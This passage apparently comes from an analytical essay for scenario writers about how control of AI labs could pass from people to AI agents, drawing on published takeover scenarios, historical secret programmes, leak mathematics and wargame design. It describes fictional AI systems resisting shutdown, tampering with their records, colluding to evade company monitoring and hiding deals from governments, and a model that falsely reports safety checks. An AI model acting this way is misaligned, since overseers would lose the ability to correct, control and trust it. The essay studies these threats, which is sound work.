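The manager in the model also knows roughly how far the subordinate shares their goals, but developers don't know this about AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard tests have failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If an agent's goals conflict badly enough with the company's, approving its preferred project could be worse than doing nothing, and a manager who knew this would refuse.

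Another assumption is that the subordinate waits for approval. AI agents haven't always waited, and OpenAI's have launched other agents with monitoring switched off. Delegation also may not produce the extra initiative that Aghion and Tirole expect, because an AI agent's diligence comes from training.

The analogy can also understate how much power people have. The formula counts every decision equally, but a chief executive who understands only one decision in ten may still control the company if that one is always about a deployment or a large training run. A writer should therefore estimate E separately for each row of the control map, since an average across thousands of coding choices is almost useless for judging control.

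### Slow erosion or a contest between AI systems

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system seizes power. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI systems can fill most of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if elections and shareholder meetings continue.

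In this account, when people lose control in one area, this causes them to lose it in another. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on shaping laws, and the new laws may make it easier to replace more people with AI. Each replacement can look reasonable to whoever makes it, and people may lose control without a coup they could resist or a single date on which it happened.

Something similar could happen inside a lab. OpenAI's staff were able to defeat the board in 2023 because the company needed them. It would need them less with each job that AI agents took over. Managers would also have less reason to consult the remaining employees, who would then know less and find it harder to object.

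People with honest AI advisers would probably notice what they were losing and act to stop it if their company or government could slow down on its own. They seem less likely to act when any company that keeps people in slow jobs falls behind one that doesn't. Everyone might understand the problem and still wait for someone else to move first.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a much faster loss of control, in which some AI systems seek power. It makes two main changes to AI 2027. OpenBrain has two American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, only a month behind it, and the misaligned Agent-4 resists shutdown.

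By early October 2027, Deep-1, a model belonging to the Chinese company DeepCent, is "de facto running the show". It handles security, writes training code and chooses experiments. People still work at DeepCent and monitor the model, but nobody seems to have decided that it should run the company. When Chinese hackers steal Agent-4, which secretly helps them, DeepCent's staff let Deep-1 study the stolen copy. The two systems evade the company's monitoring and agree to work together.

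Later the same month, people at DeepCent still make an important go/no-go decision. Deep-1 persuades most of the experts to doubt American evidence against Agent-4, but the company freezes its copies of Agent-4 anyway as a precaution. By then Agent-4 has made Deep-1 far more capable, and it gets copies of itself out before the freeze takes full effect. The people at DeepCent keep their authority but don't know enough to use it in time.

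In the United States, government scientists supervise a test in which Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, examine each other. The AI systems do nearly all the work, and Agent-4 has tampered with its records, so the results are ambiguous. The president nevertheless orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. Although he has lost control of the review, he still controls the decision because he is willing to act without proof.

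By December, Agent-4 and Deep-1's successor control weapons in several countries. They negotiate directly with Elara-3, and the three systems agree on a treaty to limit AI development and a secret division of outer space. Elara-3, which advises the White House honestly, tells it everything, and the White House accepts both agreements. The other two systems tell their governments only about the treaty. The United States, China and a handful of other countries sign it, but only the American leaders know about the division of space.

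The scenario depends on some generous assumptions. Its author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Daniel Kokotajlo finds the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in the team's wargames. One reader objected that the scenario assumes too much competence from the public and the American government.

A writer can tell which kind of story they have by making every AI system in it honest and loyal to its users, then working through the plot again. The competing-AIs scenario would change completely, since nobody would help Agent-4 escape or hide the terms of a deal. A story of slow erosion might end much as before, because it depends on institutions needing people less. A story can also combine the two. Deep-1 can plot at DeepCent only because the company had already handed it so much of the work, for reasons that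 probably seemed ordinary.

### Reasons to expect slower change

Sceptics used to have a strong argument that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research, because Anthropic itself estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research disputed that estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast.

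METR's November report on Anthropic weakened the sceptics' argument. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the company's recent acceleration to AI. If the pace was 1.9 times the old rate, as METR estimated, AI would account for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That is slightly less than a doubling, so sceptics can still argue that AI alone hasn't doubled the pace. But METR's range for the overall pace, from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, is wide enough that it may have.

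The acceleration may also be smaller than it looks. METR's measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Respondents answered quickly, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

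A better argument for slower change is that research can speed up without AI making the decisions. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use the company's models as assistants. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Claude also spends time waiting for people, which suggests that they intervene often. A scenario writer could plausibly have the pace of research double while people still make every go/no-go decision, at least for a while.

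METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions by AI systems would soon matter more. Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect a complete handoff to AI systems in 2027 or 2028. This seems to go further than some of the companies' stated aims. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is working towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but such a system could do excellent research while people still approved its training runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that designs its own successor as possible but not inevitable.

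Companies could also reserve some decisions for people, such as whether to start large training runs, deploy a model, weaken monitoring, or shut a system down, and which model to develop further. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues note that it hasn't said which ones. This requirement would help only if the people deciding had time and independent evidence. Otherwise, they would keep formal authority while the agents gained effective control.

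Even if a lab succeeds in reserving decisions for humans, very few people could end up in control. According to The Decoder, one future Anthropic describes has people still setting the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. This would prevent a full handoff to AI, but it would also remove thousands of employees who might have refused an order or reported a problem. Whether it is safer than a partial handoff at a larger company depends on who the 100 are and who can overrule them.

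### Dating each transfer

For each decision, a writer should record when agents start making proposals, when they begin to settle most cases in practice, when a person last refused a proposal, and who holds the formal right to decide at the end. A single date for when "the AI takes over" hides most of this. The invented dates below are for the closed version of Alder, in which the chief executive alone approves internal deployment.

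| Decision | Agents start proposing | Agents settle most cases | Last human refusal | Who holds the right in June 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which code to accept | February 2027 | June 2028 | October 2028 | Team leaders |
| Which experiments to run | January 2028 | December 2028 | February 2029 | Head of research |
| When training runs start | August 2028 | January 2029 | November 2028 | The manager |
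| Whether to use a model internally | June 2029 | June 2029 | Never | Chief executive |

The third column shows the change, though nobody in the last column has lost any authority. A writer can work out the dates of the change from E and e. Suppose the manager understands eight in ten of the proposed training runs in August 2028 and only one in ten by June 2029, a steady fall of seven percentage points a month. The agents are informed 90 per cent of the time, so they settle more than half the cases once E falls below about 44 per cent, which happens in early January. They have then been deciding most training runs for two months before Alder's worrying test result in March.

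The scenario needs to give a cause for each date. Perhaps the number of proposed runs triples in the autumn, and the manager starts reading summaries to keep up. The switch in June has a different cause. In March, the chief executive saw the test result and chose to use the model anyway, so a human still made that decision, however bad it was. By June, the evidence about the successor comes from the model that trained it. If the chief executive approves the successor on that evidence alone, the model has in effect made the decision.

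Companies can hand over decisions to AI systems in different orders. A cautious company might let agents choose experiments for years but never let them approve a deployment, while a company short of safety staff might automate review before it automates much of the research. Companies can also reverse these transfers after an accident. In the competing-AIs scenario, NeuroMorph takes a model off the market after it causes four deaths in a hospital, and more than doubles the share of computing power it spends on safety.

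Whether a transfer can be reversed depends on how long people would need before they could do the job again. In July 2029, Alder's board could order the manager to check every training run personally, and the order would take effect that day. But the manager hasn't studied most runs since the winter, and the engineers who could help have spent a year reading the agents' explanations of their own code. If they need six weeks to catch up, the board must either stop training for that long or let the agents keep deciding until September.

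## Testing plausibility against secret programmes of the past

Readers often doubt a scenario because it requires people to keep a secret. They ask how 200 employees could hide a powerful AI system for a year, or how a hidden loyalty could survive a decade of use by suspicious governments. The writer can roughly check this against secret programmes of the past. This means finding a real secret of similar size, working out who decided, who knew, how long it lasted and what ended it, and considering what would differ at an AI company.

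| | Who decided | Who knew | How long it stayed secret | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb | President Roosevelt, then President Truman, with a few advisers | A small part of a workforce of more than 100,000, and Soviet spies | About three years | The government announced it after bombing Hiroshima in August 1945 |
| Britain's decision to build its own bomb | Six ministers, in January 1947 | Those ministers, and the officials and scientists who did the work | 16 months | A brief statement to Parliament in May 1948 |
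| Chevaline, an upgrade to Britain's nuclear missiles | Small groups of ministers under three prime ministers | Those ministers, some officials and contractors, and American partners | About seven years | A new government told Parliament in January 1980 |
| Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines | The American CIA and the West German BND, which secretly bought it in 1970 | Intelligence officers and a few executives, but not most staff | 50 years, with public suspicion from the 1990s | Journalists obtained internal histories and published them in 2020 |

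In three of these cases, a government chose when to reveal the secret. In the fourth, Crypto AG's owners lost control of theirs, but by then they had benefited from it for decades. Four hand-picked cases can't show how often secrets last, but each contains something that readers might reject as far-fetched if it appeared in a scenario.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project divided its workers into compartments. According to the Nuclear Museum, every employee wore a badge showing their job and level of clearance, and construction workers and junior engineers learned only what their own tasks required. At the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, ordinary workers saw huge quantities of material go into the plants and nothing come out.

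It is still hard to say how many people knew what the plants were for. The local newspaper claimed in August 1945 that only a few top scientists, engineers and officers had known. Gest, who had worked in the chemistry division at Oak Ridge, calls this a ridiculous myth in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Stimson, the secretary of war, claimed more narrowly in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that few scientists knew the whole process. A scenario should distinguish between knowing a programme's purpose and knowing how it works, because a person can expose the first without being able to explain the second.

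The Soviet Union knew about the American atomic bomb project almost three years before Harry Truman did. Soviet agents had been reporting on the work since the summer of 1942, as Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project*. Truman was not told about the bomb as vice president, and learned of it only after Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945 and he became president. Stimson mentioned it to him shortly after he took office, but wrote in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945) that he had not pursued the matter because the new president was under so much pressure. Truman received a full briefing on 25 April, which took 45 minutes.

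For 13 days Truman had formal authority over a weapon he barely knew about. Stimson, who briefed him, also gained influence over the policy that followed. His memorandum proposed a select committee to recommend policy, and in early May he became its head. A scenario in which a chief executive dies or resigns can include the same gap between authority and knowledge. The successor has the authority to decide, but depends on whoever explains what the unreleased systems can do and suggests who should advise on them.

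#### A petition that arrived too late

Some Manhattan Project scientists wanted a say in how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck argued that the United States should first demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited area. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, four senior scientists who advised Stimson's committee disagreed with this proposal, and Stimson's committee followed their advice.

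Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the effort in 1939, then wrote to the president directly. *Szilard Petition* (Szilard, 1945) opened with a warning that discoveries unknown to the public might soon affect the nation's welfare. Szilard asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. About 70 people signed in Chicago, and Gest found another 67 signatures from Oak Ridge in the National Archives. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, talked a colleague out of circulating the petition.

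Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. He handed over the petition on 19 July, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, sent it through several offices. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still in Europe, and an assistant put it in a secret file. The United States bombed Hiroshima five days later. Neither Truman nor Stimson had seen the petition, and the government kept it classified until 1958.

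Nobody had to refuse the scientists, because Groves controlled the route their objection took and used up 13 of the 18 days left. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, had higher rank and got further with his dissent. He sat on Stimson's committee and opposed using the bomb without warning. He left his post on 1 July and got a meeting with Truman, but the plan did not change. If a safety researcher in a scenario sends a warning to the board, the writer should decide who receives it before the board does and how many days remain before the decision.

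#### The scientists' second attempt

The same community was much more effective once the secret was out. The army backed a bill that would have left it with great power over atomic research. Many scientists at Oak Ridge and elsewhere opposed the bill, according to a history from Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants. Truman withdrew his support. Groves disliked the replacement, which he thought weak on security. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* credits the scientists with pressing the argument that the first bill gave the military too much control. Truman signed the new act on 1 August 1946, exactly a year after the petition reached Stimson's office, and a civilian commission took over in January 1947.

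In 1945 the Manhattan Project scientists could appeal only to people inside the project, but in 1946 they could go to Congress and the newspapers. Openness was not the only difference, since by 1946 the war was over and the scientists had public sympathy. Still, the comparison makes a slow political response to an AI project more believable after disclosure than before it. It also suggests that a new law may take a year, and a fast scenario would end before then.

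### Two British secrets

The British prime minister Clement Attlee settled whether Britain would build an atomic bomb by choosing which ministers would decide. In October 1946 his finance minister, Hugh Dalton, and his trade minister, Stafford Cripps, objected to the cost of a plant for making bomb material. Neither man belonged to the committee of six ministers that approved the bomb itself in January 1947, and most of the cabinet knew nothing about it. In May 1948 the defence minister told Parliament, in answer to a question, that Britain was developing atomic weapons, but declined to say more. When Winston Churchill returned to power in 1951, he was surprised to find that the previous government had spent nearly £100 million on the work without Parliament noticing.

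Attlee sent the decision to a new committee without Dalton and Cripps, so he did not need to overrule them or lie to them. A chief executive who expects two directors to object to an internal deployment could do the same with a new subcommittee. The subcommittee might vote unanimously, and its minutes would show no dissent.

Chevaline is a better test of what happens when leaders change. The programme was meant to get the warheads of Britain's Polaris missiles past the defences around Moscow. It began under Edward Heath, a Conservative, and continued under the Labour prime ministers Harold Wilson and James Callaghan. The cost grew from an early estimate of about £175 million to about £1 billion, partly because of inflation. Margaret Thatcher's defence secretary told Parliament the programme's name and cost only in January 1980. Parliament's spending committee later complained that it should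 have known much earlier.

A new chief executive who exposes a predecessor's secret, as writers like to have happen, needs a motive. Wilson and Callaghan each inherited Chevaline and kept it quiet, even though Wilson had taken over from the opposing party. By the time a successor learns of such a programme, the money is spent, cancelling it would be embarrassing, and the officials who understand it want to carry on. Thatcher's government did have a motive to reveal Chevaline, since the news embarrassed a Labour opposition that was deeply divided over nuclear weapons.

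### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, which trusted it partly because it was Swiss and apparently neutral. Its owners weakened many of the machines so that American and West German intelligence could read the messages. At one point the intercepted messages supplied roughly 90 per cent of the BND's reporting on foreign diplomacy. The BND withdrew in about 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

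This case is the closest of the four to an AI system with a secret loyalty. Customers could test the product and use it every day, yet it still served somebody else. Most of the people who built and sold it were sincere, which made them convincing.

Some employees did notice. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, who had been repairing weaknesses in Syria's machines. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the arrangement. He spoke publicly about his suspicions after his release, and newspapers investigated. Several governments cancelled contracts, but others, reportedly including Iran, kept buying. The company denied everything, and its critics could not prove their case without documents.

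The secret lasted about 22 years or 50, depending on whether suspicion counts as exposure. A scenario with a secretly loyal AI system could include a similarly long period between the first suspicions and confirmation, when a few engineers and journalists suspect the truth but most customers don't believe them.

### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a secret should last given the number of people who know it. He wanted to test popular claims, such as that NASA faked the moon landings. His model assumes that each person who knows the secret has the same small chance each year of exposing it, deliberately or by accident.

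If N people know, and each has a probability p of exposing the secret in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so in that year is:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that the secret comes out within t years is then:

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

To estimate p, Grimes used three American secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee experiment, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. He assumed that by the time each secret came out, its chance of exposure had reached at least one half. For PRISM, with 30,000 agency staff and six years of secrecy, this gives a p of 4.09 in a million per year. Tuskegee gives almost the same figure, but the FBI case gives 245 in a million.

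Grimes used the lowest figure, to be generous to the conspirators. If 5,000 people know a secret for three years, that figure gives a φ of about 0.0202, a φt of about 0.061 and an L of 5.9 per cent. The table also shows the result with his highest figure.

| People who know, for three years | Chance of exposure at 4.09 in a million | Chance of exposure at 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06% | 3.6% |
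| 200 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 5,000 | 5.9% | 88% |

The difference between the columns matters more than any single number. A secret shared by 5,000 people is fairly safe on one of the paper's estimates and almost certain to come out on the other.

### What the critics found

Within days of publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the formula fails if the number of people who know the secret changes over time. Some of Grimes's graphs showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling as conspirators died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) accepted the criticism in *Correction* and replaced φt with the sum of φ over the whole period. Results for a constant number of people, including those in the table above, did not change.

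The formula also treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the average number of leaks, so the average can never exceed one a year, however many people know. This makes little difference when few people know the secret, but for 5,000 people at the higher rate, a formula without the cap gives a 97 per cent chance of a leak instead of 88.

The headcounts are a bigger problem. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) objects that Grimes counted the surveillance agency's entire workforce, including janitors, when perhaps only hundreds or tens of people knew about the programme. Grimes did this knowingly, because a larger headcount gives a lower p. But if only 300 people knew, p would be about 409 in a million, a hundred times higher. A secret shared by 50 people would then have a 5.9 per cent chance of exposure over three years,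 the same as one shared by 5,000 people on the original estimate.

The famous figure of four in a million is a rate per employee of a large agency. Applying it to 50 people who all know the secret confuses employees with people who know, and makes a small conspiracy look about a hundred times safer than the same evidence might justify. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the corrected formula but keeps the old rate, so its estimate still rests on the same three cases.

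#### Leaks that expose nothing

The model also assumes that one leak is enough. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes the Manhattan Project's own security records. From September 1943, investigators looked into more than 1,500 cases in which information had reached people who should not have had it, most of them through careless talk. In one case, clergymen in the South preached about the energy in uranium 235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

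The project had roughly 125,000 workers over about two years, so it had around six leaks a year for every thousand people, well over a thousand times Grimes's rate. None of them revealed the project to the public. More recently, over two dozen employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios about unreleased models. Even if the companies had 20,000 staff between them, that would be more than one in a thousand, about 300 times Grimes's rate for a whole year. Partial leaks seem to be common and decisive ones rare, so a scenario can include many partial leaks without a decisive one.

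Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that people often ignore or disbelieve a leak, and that many plans need secrecy only for a while. In a scenario where a chief executive needs 18 months to take power, the plan can succeed even if historians learn the truth ten years later.

Hagen also reports an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, who pointed out that the people who exposed Grimes's three secrets had not taken part in them. Frederic Whitehurst found misconduct by others in the FBI laboratory. Peter Buxtun, a worried health official, learned about the Tuskegee study through his job, and its results had already appeared in medical journals. Hagen thinks it fair to call these people insiders, since they worked for the institutions concerned. If he and Dentith are right, a writer should count the people in a position to find out as well as those who already know.

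### Does replacing people with AI remove the leakers?

Several of the takeover scenarios depend on the idea that automation makes secrets easier to keep, because AI systems have replaced the staff who might have revealed them. Grimes's formula seems to support this. If 50 people know a secret instead of 5,000, the chance of exposure over three years falls from 5.9 per cent to 0.06 per cent.

That comparison is fair only if the other 4,950 people never learned the secret. Suppose instead that 5,000 people know at the start and that the number falls steadily to 50 over three years. The original formula would use only the final 50 and give 0.06 per cent. The corrected one gives 3 per cent, or 72 per cent at the higher rate. In practice the number wouldn't fall, because people who lost their jobs would still know the secret, so the chance would stay at 5.9 per cent or more.

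It might well be more. Grimes suspected that removing conspirators quickly would cause panic and make the rest more likely to talk. He was thinking of assassinations, but mass redundancies could have a similar but milder effect. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses a related idea from the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. A dismissed engineer with no salary to protect has less to lose than an employee whose shares are still rising in value.

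Automation therefore protects secrets that begin after staff have been replaced. If a company replaces its safety engineers in 2028 and its chief executive gives the AI systems a secret loyalty in 2029, the former engineers have nothing to reveal. If he instead acts first and dismisses them afterwards, he leaves several thousand potential witnesses.

The argument is stronger for people who might discover the secret. Frutiger was outside the Crypto AG conspiracy, but doing his job well meant repairing the flaw his employer had built in. An AI workforce that follows instructions would not repair such a flaw unless someone had told it to look for one. Grimes's formula leaves out this effect because it counts only people who already know the secret.

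Anyone who does talk may still have better evidence if the company is small. Each person in a company of 50 may have seen the whole plan, while a typical employee in a company of thousands knows only a fragment. One person who leaves the smaller company with documents could prove what Bühler could only suspect. AI systems also produce records of their work, and somebody might notice if those records were deleted.

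On balance, I think the claim is right for a secret that starts late, stays inside the company and harms no outsider who would investigate. Most published scenarios apply it more widely.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Historians can study only the secrets that came out. Maximator, an alliance of European intelligence services, began in 1976, but the public heard of it only in 2020, when the computer scientist Bart Jacobs described it in an academic journal. Without his article, it might still be missing from lists of long-lasting secrets, as others presumably are. These omissions make secrets look harder to keep than they are. The inflated headcounts in Grimes's estimates have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

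Security staff have the same blind spot. The Manhattan Project's internal history, written in 1944, concluded that investigators had prevented any substantial loss of information to spies. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) notes that this was wrong. A head of security in a scenario may likewise be sincere but mistaken in reporting that nothing has leaked.

Governments also had legal powers that a company lacks. Manhattan Project staff who talked carelessly usually got a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act. The government could classify Szilard's petition, although he said it contained nothing secret. An AI company can dismiss or sue an employee but can't imprison one, unless the state takes over the project and applies its secrecy laws.

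This difference is easy to exaggerate. The Manhattan Project's history attributes the project's security mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, not to fear of punishment. Employees of AI companies have weaker motives of the same kind, such as the belief that publicity would help a less careful rival. But they can lose that belief suddenly. A researcher who decides that the company itself is the danger may have no reason left to stay silent, whereas a wartime chemist who had doubts about the bomb still wanted to defeat Japan.

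The most important difference from past secret programmes is probably that AI researchers are free to change jobs. A physicist at Los Alamos could not move to a competing laboratory for better pay, but AI researchers often do, and California law voids most contracts that would stop them. They take ideas with them even if they never break a confidentiality agreement. A lab's rivals are therefore likely to learn its methods long before the public does, much as the Soviet Union learned about the bomb before American voters did. A scenario that keeps a technique secret from every other lab for three years needs some explanation, such as very few staff or a government that restricts where they can work.

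The atomic bomb also could not stay secret once it was used, and officials knew this. The Department of Energy's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* explains that they began preparing their announcement early in 1944, because releasing selected facts would make the remaining secrets easier to keep. A company could use an AI system to speed up its internal research without ever having to reveal the system.

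### Checking one secret

We can apply this to Alder's false safety reports. In the closed version of the story, four people know in March that the new model reports checks it never ran, and the public finds out five months later. Even at Grimes's higher rate, four people have only about a 0.04 per cent chance of exposing a secret in five months. From that figure alone, a reader would conclude that the secret was safe and that the writer had forced the leak.

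The chance that a secret is discovered depends partly on how many people could notice it without being told. Suppose 30 engineers work closely enough with the safety checks to notice that one is missing, and each has a 2 per cent chance of noticing in any month. Over five months, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 per cent. If AI agents have taken over most of this work and only three engineers remain, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the engineers notice independently, but the difference between the two results is a better measure of how automation affects secrecy than the number of people who were told.

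Someone who notices the secret may still fail to expose it. Frutiger noticed in the 1970s and lost his job, and the company's secret lasted another 43 years. The scenario writer has to decide what Alder does with the first engineer who asks about a missing check, whether that engineer has kept a copy of the report, and which rival would hire them the following week.

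## Giving the lab's factions roles in a wargame

In a wargame, one person decides what Alder does about an engineer who asks about a missing safety check, and another decides how the engineer responds. A writer working alone has to make both choices. Players take roles and act in turns, while a facilitator applies the rules, plays any role without a player, and tells the players what happened.

Some evidence suggests that acting out the factions' roles works better than imagining both sides. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites research in which both experts and novices forecast decisions in conflicts poorly when they only tried to put themselves in someone else's position. People who acted out the roles and dealt with one another did much better. Researchers could check those forecasts because they knew how the conflicts had ended, but nobody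 can check a game about a lab in 2029 that way. A game is therefore safer for finding moves the writer has missed than for predicting which of them will happen.

Most games about AI treat the lab as a single actor or leave it out, so anyone who wants to play its factions has to add them. A faction is a group inside the lab with its own aims, information and means of acting.

### How existing games represent the lab

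RAND's Day After AGI exercises deal with crises involving artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario about rogue AI agents. In each run, 10 to 16 people played the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security. Other groups in the series discuss the crisis as themselves.

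*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report on another scenario, describes six runs in which a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. The players had to judge whether the claim was true. But the company existed only in their briefing, so they could not ask its head of research whether the chief executive was right.

In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford developed, two or three people usually play each company and make its decisions together. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024) draw lessons from 43 games. Players who ran companies spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety mattered, but often put it second in their own work. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay, but no team delayed because of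 an imminent safety concern.

This is better evidence about races than about how labs make decisions. Each team had its own victory conditions, and nobody on it had the job of arguing for delay. A lab whose head of safety can withhold approval might have behaved differently, but we can't tell from these 43 games.

When players acting for the American government asked a company to build autonomous weapons, the company's team debated the request among themselves and sometimes refused. But the players for China's government and for a Chinese technology company, whom the facilitators had introduced as separate teams, spent most of their turns planning together at one table. A designer who wants factions to stay separate should probably seat them apart.

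In the early version of the game that Avin and colleagues describe, two of the eight players were the chief executive and head of AI at Alphabet, and two others held the same posts at the Chinese company Tencent. Players formed alliances across companies, including one between the two heads of AI. A game with one decision-maker per company could not have produced that alliance. In a scenario, the two heads of AI might share a worrying test result with each other before either tells their own chief executive.

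Larger games don't necessarily represent the lab in more detail. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a post by a game designer, describes a preview of The Endgame, which D. Scott Phoenix created for about 40 players. Three people played OpenAI, three played the American government, and three played the entire public. The post suggests giving each company player a fixed job, so that the chief executive allocates resources and the chief technology officer trains the models.

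The AI Futures Project runs a game based on AI 2027. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI system in one session, recalls about a dozen players, one of whom represented the whole AI safety community. In reality, many people in that community work at the labs and disagree about whether they should. Putting them all in one role removes the conflict between an employee's loyalty to the company and their loyalty to colleagues elsewhere.

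A struggle inside a lab can still arise in that game. A player in another session described one in which it became important who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt (the standing instructions that every copy of a model receives), neither of which an organisation chart usually shows.

*Wargames* (Johnson, Saatchi and colleagues, 2024) used AI agents to simulate OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis 20 times, with a separate role for every important person. Each agent had its own personality and private information, and tried either to control OpenAI or to finish in the best possible position. In the simulations, informal networks mattered more than formal authority, as they did in the real crisis.

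### Designing the roles

**Choosing the factions.** The control map is a good place to start. Anyone it lists for the decision the game is about needs a role. If two people would always want the same thing and know the same facts, one player can represent both.

Each player gets a page that nobody else sees. It should contain at least one fact that others need and two aims that may conflict, such as keeping a job and refusing to sign a false record. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they were playing. A head of research and a head of safety may therefore sincerely disagree about the same test result, so the designer doesn't have to invent a villain.

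Players need permissions that name specific actions, such as "can suspend a training run for 48 hours", because a permission like "influences safety policy" gives them nothing to do. It also helps to separate giving an order from carrying it out. The chief executive writes an order, and the player with the relevant permission decides how far to follow it and what to report back. Without this rule, formal authority and effective control are the same thing in the game, and the factions can do little except argue.

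The designer should write down how many votes each decision needs, what happens in a tie, who can dismiss whom, and how long an override takes. If players can invent procedures during the game, the most confident speaker tends to win. The time an override takes matters because a board that can reverse a decision only on the next turn may act too late.

**The AI systems.** Someone other than the facilitator should play the lab's AI, because the facilitator already decides too much. In the session Adler describes, dice determined the AI's values. The AI he played had to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it wasn't evil. If the roll is secret, the other players, like a real lab, can't be sure of the AI's values.

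In a game set inside a lab, the AI player's most important job is often to write the summaries that other players read. The role sheet should state exactly what the AI player represents. Some players in The Endgame were unsure whether "The AI" was a superintelligence or a group of people misusing powerful models. Copies of a model that have the same instructions can share a player, but if two factions write different instructions, each version needs its own player.

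Adler points out that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. A designer can partly make up for this by giving the AI player extra time, a partner, or copies of every message sent through the lab's systems. A reader of the megagame post suggested letting an online audience play the AI together.

A player who leaks something tells the facilitator privately what they are handing over and to whom. An anonymous warning should rarely change much, as the response to the Axios report suggests, but a document can let a board or a government act on the next turn. The chief executive then learns how many people had access to the document, but not which of them leaked it.

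A player who resigns should stay in the game, because they lose their permissions but keep their knowledge. One possible rule for whether colleagues follow depends on whether they have heard about the dispute, whether a rival would hire them and whether the lab needs them. If all three are true, they follow on a die roll of three or more. If only two are true, they follow on a five or six. Otherwise they stay. The numbers are guesses, but players can object to them before the game starts.

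### Six people at Alder

This example uses the closed version of Alder and starts in March 2029, just after the test that exposed the new model's false safety reports. Six people play the lab. A seventh plays the model, and the facilitator plays the rival, the government, the press and the rest of the board. The three turns are set in March, late April and June, and each takes about half an hour to play.

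| Role | Private information | Aims | Can do without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The test result; the rival may be only four months behind | Keep the lead and the job | Approve internal use; dismiss any employee |
| Head of research | The test result; a full repair takes seven weeks | Have a successor ready by June | Move engineers between projects |
| Head of safety | The test result and the records behind it | Stop the false reports without losing influence | Order more tests; write to the director |
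| Training manager | The test result; no longer understands most training runs | Avoid blame for delays | Start or suspend a training run |
| Director | Only the quarterly summary | Protect the company's reputation | Demand documents; call a board vote |
| Engineer | A safety check is missing from their own records | Keep the job, but sign nothing false | Copy records, talk to anyone, resign |

Both runs below are invented. In the first, the six players act as a unit. They read all six sheets, talk for ten minutes each turn and give the facilitator one order, which Alder carries out exactly as written.

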